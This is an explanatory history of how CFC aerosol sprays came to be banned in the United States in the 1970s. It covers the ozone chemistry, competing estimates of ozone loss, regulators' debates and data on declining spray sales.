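# How CFC sprays came to be restricted in the 1970s: scientists, consumers and the question of expert-led regulation

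## What did Molina and Rowland warn of in 1974?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. From the 1950s they propelled hair spray, deodorant and many other products out of spray cans, and they also cooled refrigerators and air conditioners. In June 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a short paper in the journal *Nature* arguing that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 50 kilometres above the ground. There, they warned, the gases would break apart and release chlorine that would destroy ozone, the form of oxygen that shields living things from the sun's most harmful ultraviolet light. By 1978 the United States had banned most CFC sprays, although nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone.

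People often describe the episode as a case of experts winning regulation without mass public alarm. Testing that account starts with what the experts knew in 1974. They had a chain of reasoning based partly on laboratory measurements and partly on calculation, but they had not observed any damage.

### The gas in the can

The two most important compounds here are CFC-11 (CCl₃F) and CFC-12 (CCl₂F₂). Researchers at General Motors invented CFCs in the early 1930s, as Hoffmann and Klauder recount in *Fluorocarbons*, the environmental impact statement they compiled for the US Food and Drug Administration in 1978. The researchers wanted a better refrigerant than ethylene, which burned, sulphur dioxide, which was toxic and corrosive, or ammonia, which was flammable, toxic and corrosive. CFCs did not burn, had low toxicity and reacted with very little, because the carbon–fluorine bond is strong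 and strengthens the carbon–chlorine bonds beside it.

The spray can followed after the Second World War, when researchers at the US Department of Agriculture found that insecticide worked much better if a pressurised refrigerant, called the propellant, blew it out as a fine mist. In a CFC can, most of the propellant is liquid mixed with the product, and the rest is vapour that presses down from above. When the user opens the valve, the vapour forces the liquid up a tube and out of the nozzle. The propellant in the liquid boils as soon as it reaches ordinary air pressure, breaking the product into tiny droplets. More propellant evaporates inside the can to replace the lost vapour, so the last spray is about as strong as the first.

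Manufacturers set the force of a spray by blending CFC-11 and CFC-12. At 70°F (21°C), CFC-12 exerts about 70 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, while CFC-11 is a liquid just below its boiling point. Mixing the two gives a pressure in between, and the mixture became the standard propellant after low-pressure valves arrived in the 1950s.

Because the gas was inert, people could safely spray it at their own heads, and it left the can chemically unchanged. Nearly all the CFC used in sprays had escaped into the air within about six months of manufacture.

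Hoffmann and Klauder, using estimates by the consultancy Arthur D. Little, put American emissions of all fluorocarbons, the wider family that includes CFCs, at 824 million pounds (about 374,000 tonnes) in 1973, or 47 percent of the world total. Spray cans released 511 million pounds of that. Refrigeration and air conditioning were the second-largest source, at about 26 percent of the American total. For CFC-11 and CFC-12 alone, the American figure was 673 million pounds, or 43 percent of world emissions of the two, of which American sprays released 486 million pounds.

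CFCs were the propellant in 50 to 60 percent of the roughly 3 billion aerosol cans that the industry sold in 1973, according to the Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (1975), or IMOS, a group of American agencies that studied the problem in its first year. Hair-care products, antiperspirants and deodorants accounted for three quarters of the CFC propellant. Cleaners, waxes, room fresheners and other household sprays contributed only 6 percent, since most of them used other gases. American personal-care sprays alone accounted for about a quarter of all fluorocarbon released worldwide.

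### How ozone shields the ground

Ordinary oxygen is a pair of atoms, O₂. High in the atmosphere, ultraviolet light with a wavelength below 242 nanometres splits the pair, and each loose atom can join another O₂ to make ozone, O₃. Some third molecule, which chemists write as M, has to carry off the spare energy:

O₂ + ultraviolet light → O + O

O + O₂ + M → O₃ + M

Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light too, and splits back into O₂ and O. This step does the shielding. It costs almost no ozone, because the loose atom usually joins another O₂ at once, and the energy of the light ends up as heat. An ozone molecule disappears for good when it meets a free oxygen atom:

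O₃ + O → 2 O₂

Sydney Chapman put this scheme together in 1930, as Rowland (2006) explains in *Stratospheric ozone depletion*. The balance between ozone's formation and destruction leaves only about three ozone molecules in every ten million molecules of the atmosphere, yet together with ordinary oxygen they stop all sunlight below 290 nanometres. Some light between 290 and 320 nanometres, a band called UV-B, gets through, and the amount that reaches the ground depends on how much ozone is in its path.

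Chapman's reactions alone, however, would have left up to twice as much ozone in the atmosphere as it seemed to contain. Something else had to be removing ozone, and by the 1960s chemists suspected catalysts, substances that take part in a reaction and come out unchanged, so that a trace can destroy a large amount of ozone. Around 1970 the Dutch atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen calculated that nitrogen oxides destroyed ozone about as fast as sunlight produced it, to within a factor of ten.

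That finding contributed to a dispute over supersonic airliners, whose engines would emit nitrogen oxides directly into the stratosphere. In 1971 the US Department of Transportation set up a programme to study the danger. The department spent $21 million and other agencies an estimated $60 million more, according to Lubkin's *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere*, a survey in the October 1975 issue of *Physics Today*. More than a dozen groups estimated how much ozone the aircraft would destroy. Ozone loss had also been linked to skin cancer during the dispute, before anyone suspected that spray cans could damage the ozone layer. When the question of CFCs arose, researchers therefore already had working models of how gases rise and mix, and only had to add the reactions of chlorine.

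The evidence for the cancer link was strong for the common, rarely fatal skin cancers and weaker for melanoma, the dangerous kind. The IMOS task force pointed out that rates of the common cancers doubled with every 8 to 11 degrees of latitude towards the equator, where ultraviolet light is stronger, and that experimenters had produced skin cancers in animals with ultraviolet lamps. From the latitude pattern, it estimated that each 1 percent of ozone lost would eventually add between 2,100 and 15,000 cases a year among light-skinned Americans, who had about 300,000 cases a year at the time. The middle estimate of 6,000 was a rise of 2 percent, but the wide range shows how rough the method was. Damage to crops, plankton and climate was also possible, but the task force had much less evidence about it.

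### From the spray can to the stratosphere

The British scientist James Lovelock had built a detector sensitive enough to find CFC-11 at tens of parts per trillion. He found it in the air near his home in western Ireland, and then in every sample from a voyage of the research ship *Shackleton* from England to Antarctica in 1971. Rowland (1995) starts from these measurements in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*. The gas had no known natural source, and the amount in the air roughly matched everything that industry had ever made, so evidently very little was removing it.

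Rowland, who had worked on radioactive tracers since the 1950s, asked his sponsor, the US Atomic Energy Commission, to let him study what would happen to the molecule. Molina joined him in 1973 as a postdoctoral researcher and chose the topic from several on offer. Neither had much experience in atmospheric chemistry.

Molina and Rowland considered the processes that usually remove compounds from the lower atmosphere. Coloured compounds absorb visible light and break apart, but CFCs are transparent to all the sunlight that reaches the lower air. Rain washes out compounds that dissolve easily. CFCs barely dissolve in water, so the oceans were unlikely to remove them either. The hydroxyl radical (OH), a highly reactive fragment of water, breaks down nearly all compounds with a carbon-hydrogen bond, but CFC-11 and CFC-12 contain no hydrogen.

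So the molecules wander, and eventually some of them rise past 25 or 30 kilometres. Most of the oxygen and ozone now lies below them, and they meet ultraviolet light of wavelengths that never reach the ground:

CCl₃F + ultraviolet light → CCl₂F + Cl

At any moment only a tiny share of the CFC in the atmosphere is that high, so the average molecule lasts a long time, 40 to 150 years by Molina and Rowland's calculation. They also calculated that if emissions held steady, the amount in the air would rise to 10 to 30 times its early-1970s level before CFCs were destroyed as fast as they were released.

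The freed chlorine atom then does two things in turn:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Adding the two reactions and cancelling what appears on both sides gives O₃ + O → 2 O₂. Ozone breaks down naturally by this same reaction, but chlorine makes it happen faster. The second reaction releases the chlorine atom used in the first, which can then react with another ozone molecule. The second reaction also uses up an oxygen atom that might otherwise have formed ozone.

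How often can one atom go round? The cycle breaks off when chlorine meets methane in place of ozone and forms hydrogen chloride, HCl, which leaves ozone alone. At 30 kilometres, by Rowland's figures, a chlorine atom is about a thousand times likelier to react with ozone. If each round carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping, the average run is about a thousand rounds, and Lubkin gave that number in 1975. But hydroxyl can pull the chlorine out again:

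OH + HCl → H₂O + Cl

The ozone destruction ends when the chlorine sinks back to the lower atmosphere and rain removes it. Rowland later estimated that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules. In 1974, the world was releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year.

Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had found the chlorine cycle earlier in 1973, while thinking about volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle. Molina and Rowland found it independently before that work was published. At first researchers had not thought the cycle important because they knew of no large source of chlorine in the stratosphere, but hair spray turned out to be one.

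### The first estimates

In their *Nature* paper, Molina and Rowland compared CFCs with a fleet of stratospheric aircraft rather than forecasting how much ozone would be lost. At 1972 production rates, CFCs would eventually release about as many chlorine atoms as the aircraft would have released nitric oxide molecules, and modellers had estimated that such a fleet would thin the ozone by 6 percent. Chlorine could also be a considerably more efficient catalyst than nitric oxide. They wrote that the atmosphere's capacity to absorb chlorine was probably too small even for emissions at the time.

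Rowland (1987) wrote that the paper "passed almost unnoticed". In the summer of 1974, he and Molina wrote a 150-page report and took five copies to the September meeting of the American Chemical Society, which organised a press conference. Within weeks they had distributed about 250 more.

Percentage estimates of ozone loss now began to appear in print, in two kinds that cannot be compared directly. A steady-state figure is the loss that would eventually be reached if emissions continued at a constant rate for many decades. A dated forecast gives the loss by a particular year, usually on the assumption that emissions keep growing until then. *Estimates of possible future ozone reductions from continued use of fluoro‐chloro‐methanes* (Crutzen, 1974) and *Chlorofluoromethanes in the environment* (Rowland and Molina, 1975), the published version of the long report, gave steady-state figures.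 Michael McElroy's group at Harvard produced the best-known dated forecast, which reached lawyers through the Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges*.

| Estimate | Assumed emissions | Predicted loss of ozone |
|---|---|---|
| Crutzen, September 1974 | Constant at the current rate | About 10%, steady state |
| Rowland and Molina, February 1975 | Constant at the current rate | Up to 15–20%, steady state |
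| IMOS task force, June 1975 | Constant at the 1972 rate | About 7%, steady state |
| Rowland, in Lubkin, October 1975 | Constant at the 1972 rate | 7–13%, steady state |
| McElroy, in Environmental Law Reporter | Growing by 10% a year | 10% within 15 years, 14% by 2000 |

The last row shows how easily the two kinds of forecast are confused. The Environmental Law Reporter said these losses would follow if use continued "at present rates", which sounds like constant emissions. Constant emissions could not have caused these losses, because CFCs take decades to build up and the models of the time put the loss so far at about 1 percent. The Harvard group had assumed that emissions would grow by 10 percent a year, enough to quadruple annual emissions in fifteen years. Treating its forecast as a constant-rate figure makes the danger look far more immediate than the other modellers thought it was.

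The steady-state figures differ mainly because chemists kept revising the reaction rates. In the autumn of 1974, a new rate for the reaction in which hydroxyl frees chlorine from HCl raised the predicted ozone loss by a factor of about 1.4. New values for the reactions of chlorine with ozone and methane then cut it by about half. Rowland told Lubkin that the changes left the prediction essentially where it had started, and he stood by 7 to 13 percent. The higher range that he and Molina had published in February may reflect only the upward revision.

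Independent groups' estimates of ozone loss agreed to within a factor of about two. This suggested that the calculations were correct, but it was weaker evidence that the models described the atmosphere accurately. Most of them were one-dimensional, treating the stratosphere as a single column of air, and an error in a shared reaction rate would affect all their results. The estimates kept changing, and by 1984 the widely accepted figure was only 2 to 4 percent, as the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported.

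### Measurement and model

When Molina and Rowland published, experiments supported only part of their argument. Lovelock had measured CFC-11 in the lower air. Laboratory workers, including Molina and Rowland, had measured how CFCs absorb ultraviolet light, and others had timed the reactions of chlorine with ozone and of ClO with oxygen atoms. Molina and Rowland relied on calculations for how slowly CFCs rise, the height at which the molecules break up, how much chlorine they release and how much ozone is lost as a result. Nobody had published a measurement of any chlorine compound in the stratosphere. The calculations covered only reactions between gases, because almost nothing was known about what chlorine might do on the surface of particles.

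In 1975 two research groups tested the middle of the chain by sending empty containers up on balloons, opening them in the stratosphere and analysing the air they brought back. The concentration of CFC-11 fell with height almost exactly as Molina and Rowland had calculated the year before, so the gas was reaching the stratosphere and ultraviolet light was destroying it there. Another researcher, Alan Lazrus, found that HCl increased with altitude, as expected if something in the stratosphere was releasing chlorine.

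Neither result showed that ozone was falling. In June 1975 the IMOS task force acknowledged that it had "almost no direct evidence" for the predicted loss and none against it. It said the models could prove wrong if scientists discovered a natural source of stratospheric chlorine far larger than the human one, or an unknown process that removed chlorine.

The ozone loss could not yet be detected. According to the models, the reduction so far was 0.5 to 1 percent, perhaps 2. Over the middle latitudes, ozone varies by 25 percent between seasons and by 5 to 10 percent from day to day. Over the northern hemisphere, it had risen by 5 to 10 percent between 1955 and 1970, probably for natural reasons. The task force judged that a human effect would have to reach 5 to 10 percent and persist for several years before anyone could detect it. Even with these natural swings, a lower average means a larger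 dose of ultraviolet light over a lifetime, but some people cited the swings as a reason not to worry about a small extra change. The physicist Richard Garwin compared their argument to refusing to prevent car accidents because they cause only a small percentage of deaths.

Waiting until ozone loss could be observed would allow further damage, because CFCs already in the lower air would keep rising after spraying stopped. The task force estimated that even with an immediate halt in 1975, the loss would still have grown to between 1.3 and 3 percent. Rowland and Molina concluded more generally that if the world stopped only once the damage was visible, the damage would first get worse and then remain significant for a century or more.

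## How did the warning become a federal ban by 1978?

Within three months of the American Chemical Society's press conference in September 1974, the warning had reached Congress and a federal regulator. Paul Rogers, who chaired a House subcommittee on health and the environment, held the first hearing before the end of the year, and Rowland and Molina testified. The companies that made CFCs announced their position at the same time. They held that the theory deserved serious consideration, that better data would come soon, and that a short wait for the data would do no significant harm. Robert Reichert, who directed government affairs in the legal department of the chemical company DuPont, summarized the position this way two years later in Huntress and Maple's *International Conference on Problems Related to the Stratosphere* (1977). Until late 1976, much of the argument in Washington was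 about whether to wait for better data.

### Petitions and refusals

On 24 November 1974 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) received a petition from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental law group, to ban CFC sprays. The NRDC relied on the Harvard group's forecast of ozone loss, which, according to the Environmental Law Reporter, implied 20 percent more skin cancer.

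The CPSC could have granted only a small part of the request. Congress had given it power over household products such as cleaners and air fresheners, but had left cosmetics, including hair sprays and deodorants, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate CFCs only in pesticides, which it estimated were less than 1 percent of the problem. No agency had authority over car air conditioners, industrial refrigeration or foam-making.

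In December 1974 the FDA asked the Council on Environmental Quality, which advised the president, to name one agency to coordinate the work. The council did not do so, but in January 1975 its chairman, Russell Peterson, a chemist who had spent 26 years at DuPont, set up the IMOS task force with the president's science adviser.

The IMOS task force reported in June 1975 that CFC releases were "a legitimate cause for concern". Unless new evidence removed that concern, it said, the country would probably have to limit CFC-11 and CFC-12 to topping up existing refrigerators and air conditioners and to sealed systems that recycled the gas. This went well beyond spray cans. The US National Academy of Sciences had begun its own study in March, and the task force said agencies should start writing rules only if the Academy confirmed the task force's assessment. On that timetable, restrictions could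 take effect by January 1978.

The task force also argued that officials should not wait for harm or public alarm before acting. When the effects of a hazard lie decades ahead, it said, current public concern may be a poor measure of how much risk is acceptable. The people using sprays in 1975 only partly overlapped with those who would bear the greatest risk 10 to 40 years later, and almost none of them would be alive after a century. The task force said that once officials had reasonable assurance that the predicted effects would occur, they should treat those effects as if they were already happening.

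The agencies did not act at first. In July 1975 the NRDC petitioned the FDA, which had power over hair sprays and deodorants. The FDA refused to act until the Academy had finished, but it asked for information on the use of CFCs in foods, drugs and cosmetics and announced that it was seriously considering restrictions. The CPSC turned down the original petition that summer. It could ban a product only if it found an unreasonable risk of injury, and according to Hoffmann and Klauder, it said it did not have enough information to judge whether CFCs depleted ozone at all.

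One commissioner, David Pittle, dissented. He was an engineer who had done research on modelling the lower atmosphere, and he expected the Academy to do little more than confirm the task force's findings. The CPSC refused again in February 1976, and Pittle dissented again. By September, ten states had joined the NRDC in a new petition.

Hoffmann and Klauder counted at least 29 states that had considered some form of legislation by February 1978, but only Oregon and Minnesota had laws banning the sale of CFC sprays. The proposals included warning labels and appeals for federal action as well as bans. In September 1976 the Michigan House voted 84 to 11 to prohibit the sale, production and use of CFC sprays from January 1978, but Michigan was not among the states with a ban in Hoffmann and Klauder's count. Ralph Cicerone, one of the discoverers of the chlorine cycle, took the vote as a sign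 of public opinion. He also said that the legislators had been waiting for the Academy's report, so the vote is evidence of the scientists' influence too.

### The Academy's advice to wait

The Academy published two reports on 13 September 1976. In one, a panel of atmospheric chemists assessed the effect on ozone. In the other, the National Research Council's *Halocarbons, Environmental Effects of Chlorofluoromethane Release* (1976), the panel's parent committee covered health, climate and policy. According to the magazine *Resources*, the Academy estimated that if the world kept releasing CFCs at the 1973 rate, ozone would eventually fall by 2 to 20 percent, with a best estimate of about 7 percent. The loss would begin at about 0.1 percent a year and reach 3.5 percent, half the best estimate, after 50 years.

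The Academy's best estimate matched the task force's. The Academy also found stronger grounds for linking ultraviolet light to melanoma, and gave more weight to the separate danger that CFCs, which trap heat the earth would otherwise radiate into space, could warm the climate.

The committee concluded that some regulation was "almost certain to be necessary at some time and to some degree of completeness", but it advised the government to put off the decision for a year or two. It recommended selective restrictions on CFCs after that if an eventual ozone loss of more than a few percent was still a major possibility. In the meantime, it recommended that Congress require labels on products that released CFCs.

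The committee's estimate of ozone loss ranged from 2 to 20 percent, so there was reason to want better numbers. According to a participant in a conference at Logan, Utah, later the same week, the committee thought reasonable people would agree that a 20 percent loss was disastrous and a 2 percent loss was not serious. The range was so wide because unidentified reactions might be occurring in the stratosphere, something in the lower atmosphere might be removing CFCs, and the models handled the movement of air crudely. The committee expected measurements already under way to reduce the uncertainty considerably within two years.

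The committee also calculated that halving the world's CFC releases in 1979 instead of 1977 would never worsen the depletion by more than one-sixth of 1 percent of the ozone layer. This assumed an eventual loss of 7 percent without controls.

A rough check gives a similar answer. A two-year delay means releasing gas at the full rate instead of half the rate, which adds the equivalent of one ordinary year's release. On the Academy's figures, a year's release lowered ozone by about 0.1 percent, which is somewhat below the committee's ceiling of about 0.17 percent but similar in size.

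The upper limit depends on the best estimate of the eventual ozone loss. If that loss were 20 percent and the effect grew in proportion, the same delay would lead to a loss of nearly half of 1 percent. But the EPA estimated that American sprays produced only about 28 percent of world emissions in 1975, so delaying a ban on those sprays alone would have destroyed less ozone than delaying a worldwide halving of emissions.

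*Resources* reported the committee's estimate that delay would cause perhaps fewer than five deaths a year after more than a century. Nonfatal cancers would be more common. At the IMOS task force's middle estimate of 6,000 cases for each 1 percent of ozone lost, a lasting loss of one-sixth of 1 percent would cause about 1,000 more cases of the common skin cancers each year among light-skinned Americans. But the effect of a delay would fade as the additional gas slowly broke down. The committee also judged that the delay would change the amount of CFCs in the air by no more than a tenth of what was already there, and that the effect on climate would probably be too small to detect.

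### Why the agencies acted within a month

At Logan on 16 September, Wilson Talley, who headed research at the EPA, said the Academy's report suggested there might be no need to speed up a decision. But on 12 October, the EPA's administrator, Russell Train, announced that the United States was starting to phase out nonessential uses of CFCs. The same day, the FDA gave notice that it would phase out such uses in the products it regulated. On 22 November the CPSC, which had twice refused to act, made a preliminary finding that CFC sprays presented an unreasonable risk and began preparing a ban.

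The agencies accepted the Academy's science, and agreed that the size of the loss was uncertain and that more research would help. But, as Hoffmann and Klauder explain, the agencies judged that the risk of lasting damage to living things and the climate was already unreasonable when the gas brought so little benefit, since most of the sprays were conveniences. The task force, which praised the Academy's review, had also recommended starting on rules at once, which it described as "not inconsistent" with the Academy's conclusion.

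That description makes sense because starting to write a rule was different from adopting one. An agency had to publish a proposal, take comments and answer them, and then perhaps defend the result in court. Pittle thought this would take two or three years in such a complicated case, and complained that the Academy had apparently not accounted for it. Starting in 1978 instead of 1976 would still delay the rule by about two years. But the agencies had less to gain by waiting for new measurements, because these would arrive while they were still working on the rule. Peterson argued at Logan that the normal procedure was slow enough to take in new discoveries before the final decision.

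Peterson turned out to be largely right. NASA had promised an assessment by September 1977, and *Chlorofluoromethanes and the Stratosphere* (Hudson, 1977) took the Academy's report as the starting point for that assessment. The agencies issued their final rule in March 1978, eighteen months after the Academy had advised waiting up to two years. But in October 1976 they had publicly announced a phaseout that would have been awkward to withdraw, so they had done more than keep their options open.

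Pittle also objected to the Academy giving advice on timing at all. Scientists could estimate how much ozone the world would lose, but how much certainty the government needed before acting was a social and legal question. Congress had told the CPSC to weigh the probability and gravity of harm against a rule's effect on a product's usefulness, cost and availability. Commissioners answered to Congress and the courts for that judgement, while a panel of scientists answered only to other scientists. Pittle thought a scientist's policy recommendation should count for no more than any other informed citizen's.

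Peterson agreed that the task force and the Academy had reached essentially the same scientific conclusions and differed only in a value judgement. This complicates the idea of expert-led regulation. Two agencies had waited more than a year for the Academy's confirmation, and the ban depended on it, but the officials who imposed the ban set aside the Academy's advice on when to act.

The agencies based their own value judgement on what the country stood to lose by being wrong. Waiting would allow some damage that nobody could reverse for decades if the theory was right, while acting would make people change their deodorant for no reason if it was wrong. Peterson pointed out that a spray deodorant cost about twice as much as a roll-on. Refrigeration, however, mattered to health and had no easy substitute, and home refrigerators accounted for less than 1 percent of world CFC releases. By dealing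 with nonessential uses first, the agencies could act without settling whether the eventual ozone loss would be 2 percent or 20.

Reichert argued for waiting. Regulators always have to act on incomplete evidence, Reichert said, so the question was when they had to decide. They should wait if delay would do little damage and bring better information, and the Academy had just put the damage at one-sixth of 1 percent. Acting early risked imposing a wider restriction than the problem required, or losses on workers and companies that later research might show to be unnecessary.

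The science was still changing. Between the task force's report and the Academy's, researchers had recognised the importance of chlorine nitrate, a compound that ties up chlorine. One member of the Logan audience said that spray cans might increase ozone by 10 percent. The Academy took the new chemistry into account and still expected a loss. Its estimate could plausibly have fallen further, as the accepted figure had by 1984, but a two-year wait would have ended well before then.

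Another speaker at Logan questioned whether the harm was serious even at 7 percent. The speaker said that moving 6 miles closer to the equator would raise a population's skin cancer rate by 1 percent, and that losing 7 percent of the ozone was equivalent to moving 84 miles south, which people did without a thought. Ruby Compton, an NRDC lawyer, replied that people chose where to live but could not choose whether someone else depleted their ozone layer. Peterson added that a shift of 84 miles could matter a good deal to crops near the edge of their range. The comparison helps put one person's cancer risk in proportion, but it leaves out the number of people exposed and assumes that skin cancer is the main harm.

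A ban would also have disadvantages for consumers, even if sprays were only a convenience. *Resources* listed the drawbacks of the alternatives. Hydrocarbon gases were cheaper but highly flammable, compressed gases such as carbon dioxide lost pressure as the can emptied, and hand pumps could not easily produce as fine and even a mist. However, many deodorants had sold well for years without a propellant.

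Most European countries and Japan were more cautious than the United States. If American sprays produced 28 percent of emissions and no other country cut back, ending them would reduce an eventual 7 percent ozone loss to about 5 percent. Erik Lykke of Norway's environment ministry told the conference that many governments, including Norway's, would probably follow if the United States went first. A British speaker doubted that regulation was necessary, since Britain had cut its use of the pesticide DDT by 95 percent through agreement with industry. Peterson answered that friendly discussion would not be enough to make companies face such hazards.

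On balance, the agencies had the better argument about sprays, even if the Academy's calculation was correct. Two more years of research could have narrowed the range of estimates but was unlikely to show that the risk was negligible, and sprays were easy to give up. The same reasoning would have been much weaker for refrigerators, where regulators had more to lose from a mistake and better estimates could have changed their decision.

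### Powers, labels and dates

The agencies still needed the legal authority to carry out the phaseout. The FDA could use the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and according to the CPSC, the FDA regulated about 85 percent of the products with CFC propellants. The other two agencies were responsible for the remaining 15 percent, but there were gaps between their powers. The IMOS task force had urged Congress to fill those gaps with a general law on toxic chemicals rather than a special one on CFCs.

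Congress worked on both a general law on toxic substances and specific powers to restrict CFCs. A Senate subcommittee under Dale Bumpers held hearings in September 1975 and again around March 1976, and both chambers drafted amendments to the Clean Air Act that would let the EPA restrict CFCs on a "reasonable anticipation of harm". The House committee explained in its report that the EPA would not need rigorous evidence of damage to health or have to refute every rival hypothesis. But Congress finished the general law first, and in October 1976 it enacted the Toxic Substances Control Act, which gave the EPA broad authority over aerosols. The CPSC then agreed to let the EPA regulate household sprays as well, so a separate CPSC ban was unnecessary.

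Warning labels came before the ban. In April 1977 the FDA ordered manufacturers to put them on food, drug and cosmetic sprays shipped across state lines after October. The label had to warn that the can contained a CFC that "may harm the public health and environment by reducing ozone in the upper atmosphere". The CPSC proposed the same warning for household products, and the EPA required pesticide labels to identify the gas.

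The task force had first suggested labels in 1975 to help manufacturers whose sprays contained no CFCs, because worried customers might otherwise avoid all sprays. By 1977 the agencies also hoped that shoppers would use fewer CFC sprays after reading the warning, while the mandatory phaseout was still being prepared. Many people had already stopped buying sprays by then.

In May 1977 the three agencies proposed a timetable for ending nonessential use. They expected it to affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion aerosol cans sold in the country each year, and to remove about 60 percent of American CFC emissions. The EPA estimated the effects in money:

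| Group | Estimated effect per year |
|---|---|
| Aerosol industry | Loss of $169–267 million, for each of four years after the ban |
| Consumers | Saving of $58–240 million |

Consumers would save money because products without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less. Across the 0.8 to 1.2 billion cans affected, that comes to between $64 million and $228 million, close to the EPA's range. Subtracting the industry's loss from this saving gives anything from a net cost of $209 million a year to a net gain of $71 million. The calculation leaves out the value of a finer spray and of the ozone layer. Even so, it supports the agencies' claim that they were not asking for a large sacrifice. Consumers as a group might gain, while the losses would fall on the companies and workers who made and filled the cans.

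The agencies issued the final order in March 1978. It kept the proposed dates, as set out in EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978):

- From 15 October 1978, chemical companies could no longer make CFCs for most aerosol products.
- From 15 December 1978, manufacturers could no longer produce the sprays themselves.
- From 15 April 1979, companies could no longer ship existing stocks between states.

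Shops could sell the cans they already had in stock. This avoided a recall, but the gas in those cans would still be released.

The order allowed essential uses to continue, including some inhaled medicines, contraceptive foams, sprays for cleaning electrical equipment and maintaining aircraft, and certain insecticides. The 1977 proposal had also exempted a warning device for mines and a fixative that laboratories used in testing for cancer. Some of these products saved lives, while others did technical jobs that the agencies accepted required a CFC. "Essential" therefore referred to the need for the gas as well as the importance of the product. Hair spray did not qualify because people could style their hair without CFCs.

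The agencies left refrigerators, air conditioners and other commercial uses for later. In 1977 they said they would propose rules for these in 1978, but in October 1978 the EPA still expected to decide sometime in 1979 whether any rules were needed.

Other countries had also begun to act by then. Sweden passed a ban in January 1978 that would start in June 1979, Canada had secured a voluntary reduction and was preparing regulations, and the Netherlands required labels. On the day of the first American deadline, the EPA said shoppers might not notice any difference, since many manufacturers had already changed to other gases or to pumps. CFC emissions from American sprays had fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, before any part of the federal ban took effect.

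## How far did Americans stop buying aerosol sprays, and why?

CFC emissions from American sprays fell by about 40 percent before the ban. This is the strongest reason to doubt that experts and officials restricted CFCs by themselves, because it suggests that millions of shoppers acted first. But the number of sprays fell by less than emissions did. American factories filled about a quarter fewer cans in 1977 than in 1973, and worry about ozone was only one of several possible reasons for that drop.

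### Pounds of gas and numbers of cans

The 1977 figure of 300 million pounds is an inference. CFC manufacturers had reported that their sales for sprays dropped 40 percent over three years, and Hoffmann and Klauder subtracted that percentage from the 1973 figure of 511 million pounds. When EPA officials published the same two numbers in October 1978, they called them the most recent official statistics, but the 1977 number was probably the same estimate rather than a second measurement.

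The amount of gas depends on three quantities:

CFC used = number of cans × share of cans containing CFCs × CFC per can

Suppose the people of a town buy 100 sprays a year, and 55 of them contain 5 ounces of CFCs each. The town uses 275 ounces of CFCs a year. A few years later, people buy 74 sprays a year, and 33 of them contain the same 5 ounces. The town's CFC use has fallen by 40 percent, to 165 ounces, although people buy only 26 percent fewer sprays.

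These numbers are close to the American ones. In 1973, 50 to 60 percent of nearly 3 billion cans used CFCs, which works out at about 5 ounces each. The 26 percent fall comes from a count of cans in *Aerosols and Alternatives* (Roberts, 1983), a doctoral thesis sponsored by the British branch of Johnson Wax, a maker of polishes and household sprays.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) gives yearly totals for the gases themselves. An accounting firm compiled the totals from the companies' own returns without independently checking them. The totals leave out the Soviet Union and a few other producers, and separate figures for propellants begin only in 1976.

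| Year | Cans filled in the US (millions) | Change | World output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 (million pounds) | Change | World sales as propellant (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 2,902 | | 1,703 | | |
| 1974 | 2,722 | −6% | 1,791 | +5% | |
| 1975 | 2,354 | −14% | 1,532 | −14% | |
| 1976 | 2,295 | −3% | 1,655 | +8% | 953 |
| 1977 | 2,150 | −6% | 1,551 | −6% | 773 |
| 1978 | 2,231 | +4% | 1,501 | −3% | 677 |

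Between 1975 and 1980, the United States exported about 120 million more aerosol cans a year than it imported, or 5 percent of its output, so the number filled there was close to the number bought. The average American bought 12.6 cans a year in the first half of the 1970s and 9.7 in the second.

In 1977, the lowest year of the decade, production of spray cans was still about three quarters of its peak. The popular story that Americans cut their purchases of sprays by half is therefore wrong.

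Most of the drop in CFC output in 1975 took place in the United States, although *Resources* reported that all of it did. Hoffmann and Klauder put the American fall at about 20 percent. They estimated that the country made about 35 percent of the world's CFC-11 and half of its CFC-12, so a 20 percent fall would be roughly 155 million pounds. World output fell by 259 million pounds, so about 100 million pounds of the loss must have occurred in other countries, where governments were generally less worried about sprays. That suggests a cause that the industrial economies shared, most obviously the recession.

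*Resources* also reported that the use and release of CFCs kept falling in 1976. But world output rose by 8 percent that year, though that figure includes CFCs for refrigerators and foam as well as sprays.

A fall in output takes time to reduce releases into the air. The manufacturers' association estimated that world releases of the two gases fell by only about 2 percent in 1975, when output fell by 14 percent. People were still emptying cans filled the year before, and old refrigerators went on leaking.

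### Which sprays disappeared

Roberts also gives the share of American production that went to each kind of product in 1970, 1976 and 1980. Multiplying these shares by the number of cans gives approximate totals:

| Millions of cans | 1970 | 1976 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair sprays | 600 | 500 | 390 |
| Deodorants, other personal care and medicines | 660 | 460 | 320 |
| All other sprays | 1,360 | 1,330 | 1,450 |

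Nearly all the decline between 1970 and 1976 was in hair sprays and personal-care products, which also produced most of the CFC emissions from sprays. All other sprays combined, including paint, polish and insecticide, barely changed. Personal-care sprays fell by about half between 1970 and 1980, but by then the ban had been in force for more than a year.

How much CFC use fell because people gave up sprays depends heavily on which sprays they gave up. If the 752 million cans lost between 1973 and 1977 had been an ordinary mix of sprays, losing them would have cut CFC use by 26 percent. Companies would have had to make the rest of the 40 percent cut by changing propellants or putting less CFC in each can.

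At the other extreme, every lost can might have contained CFCs. The number of CFC cans would then have fallen by 47 percent, from about 1,600 million to about 850 million. That would be more than enough to explain the fall in emissions, even if no company had changed its propellant.

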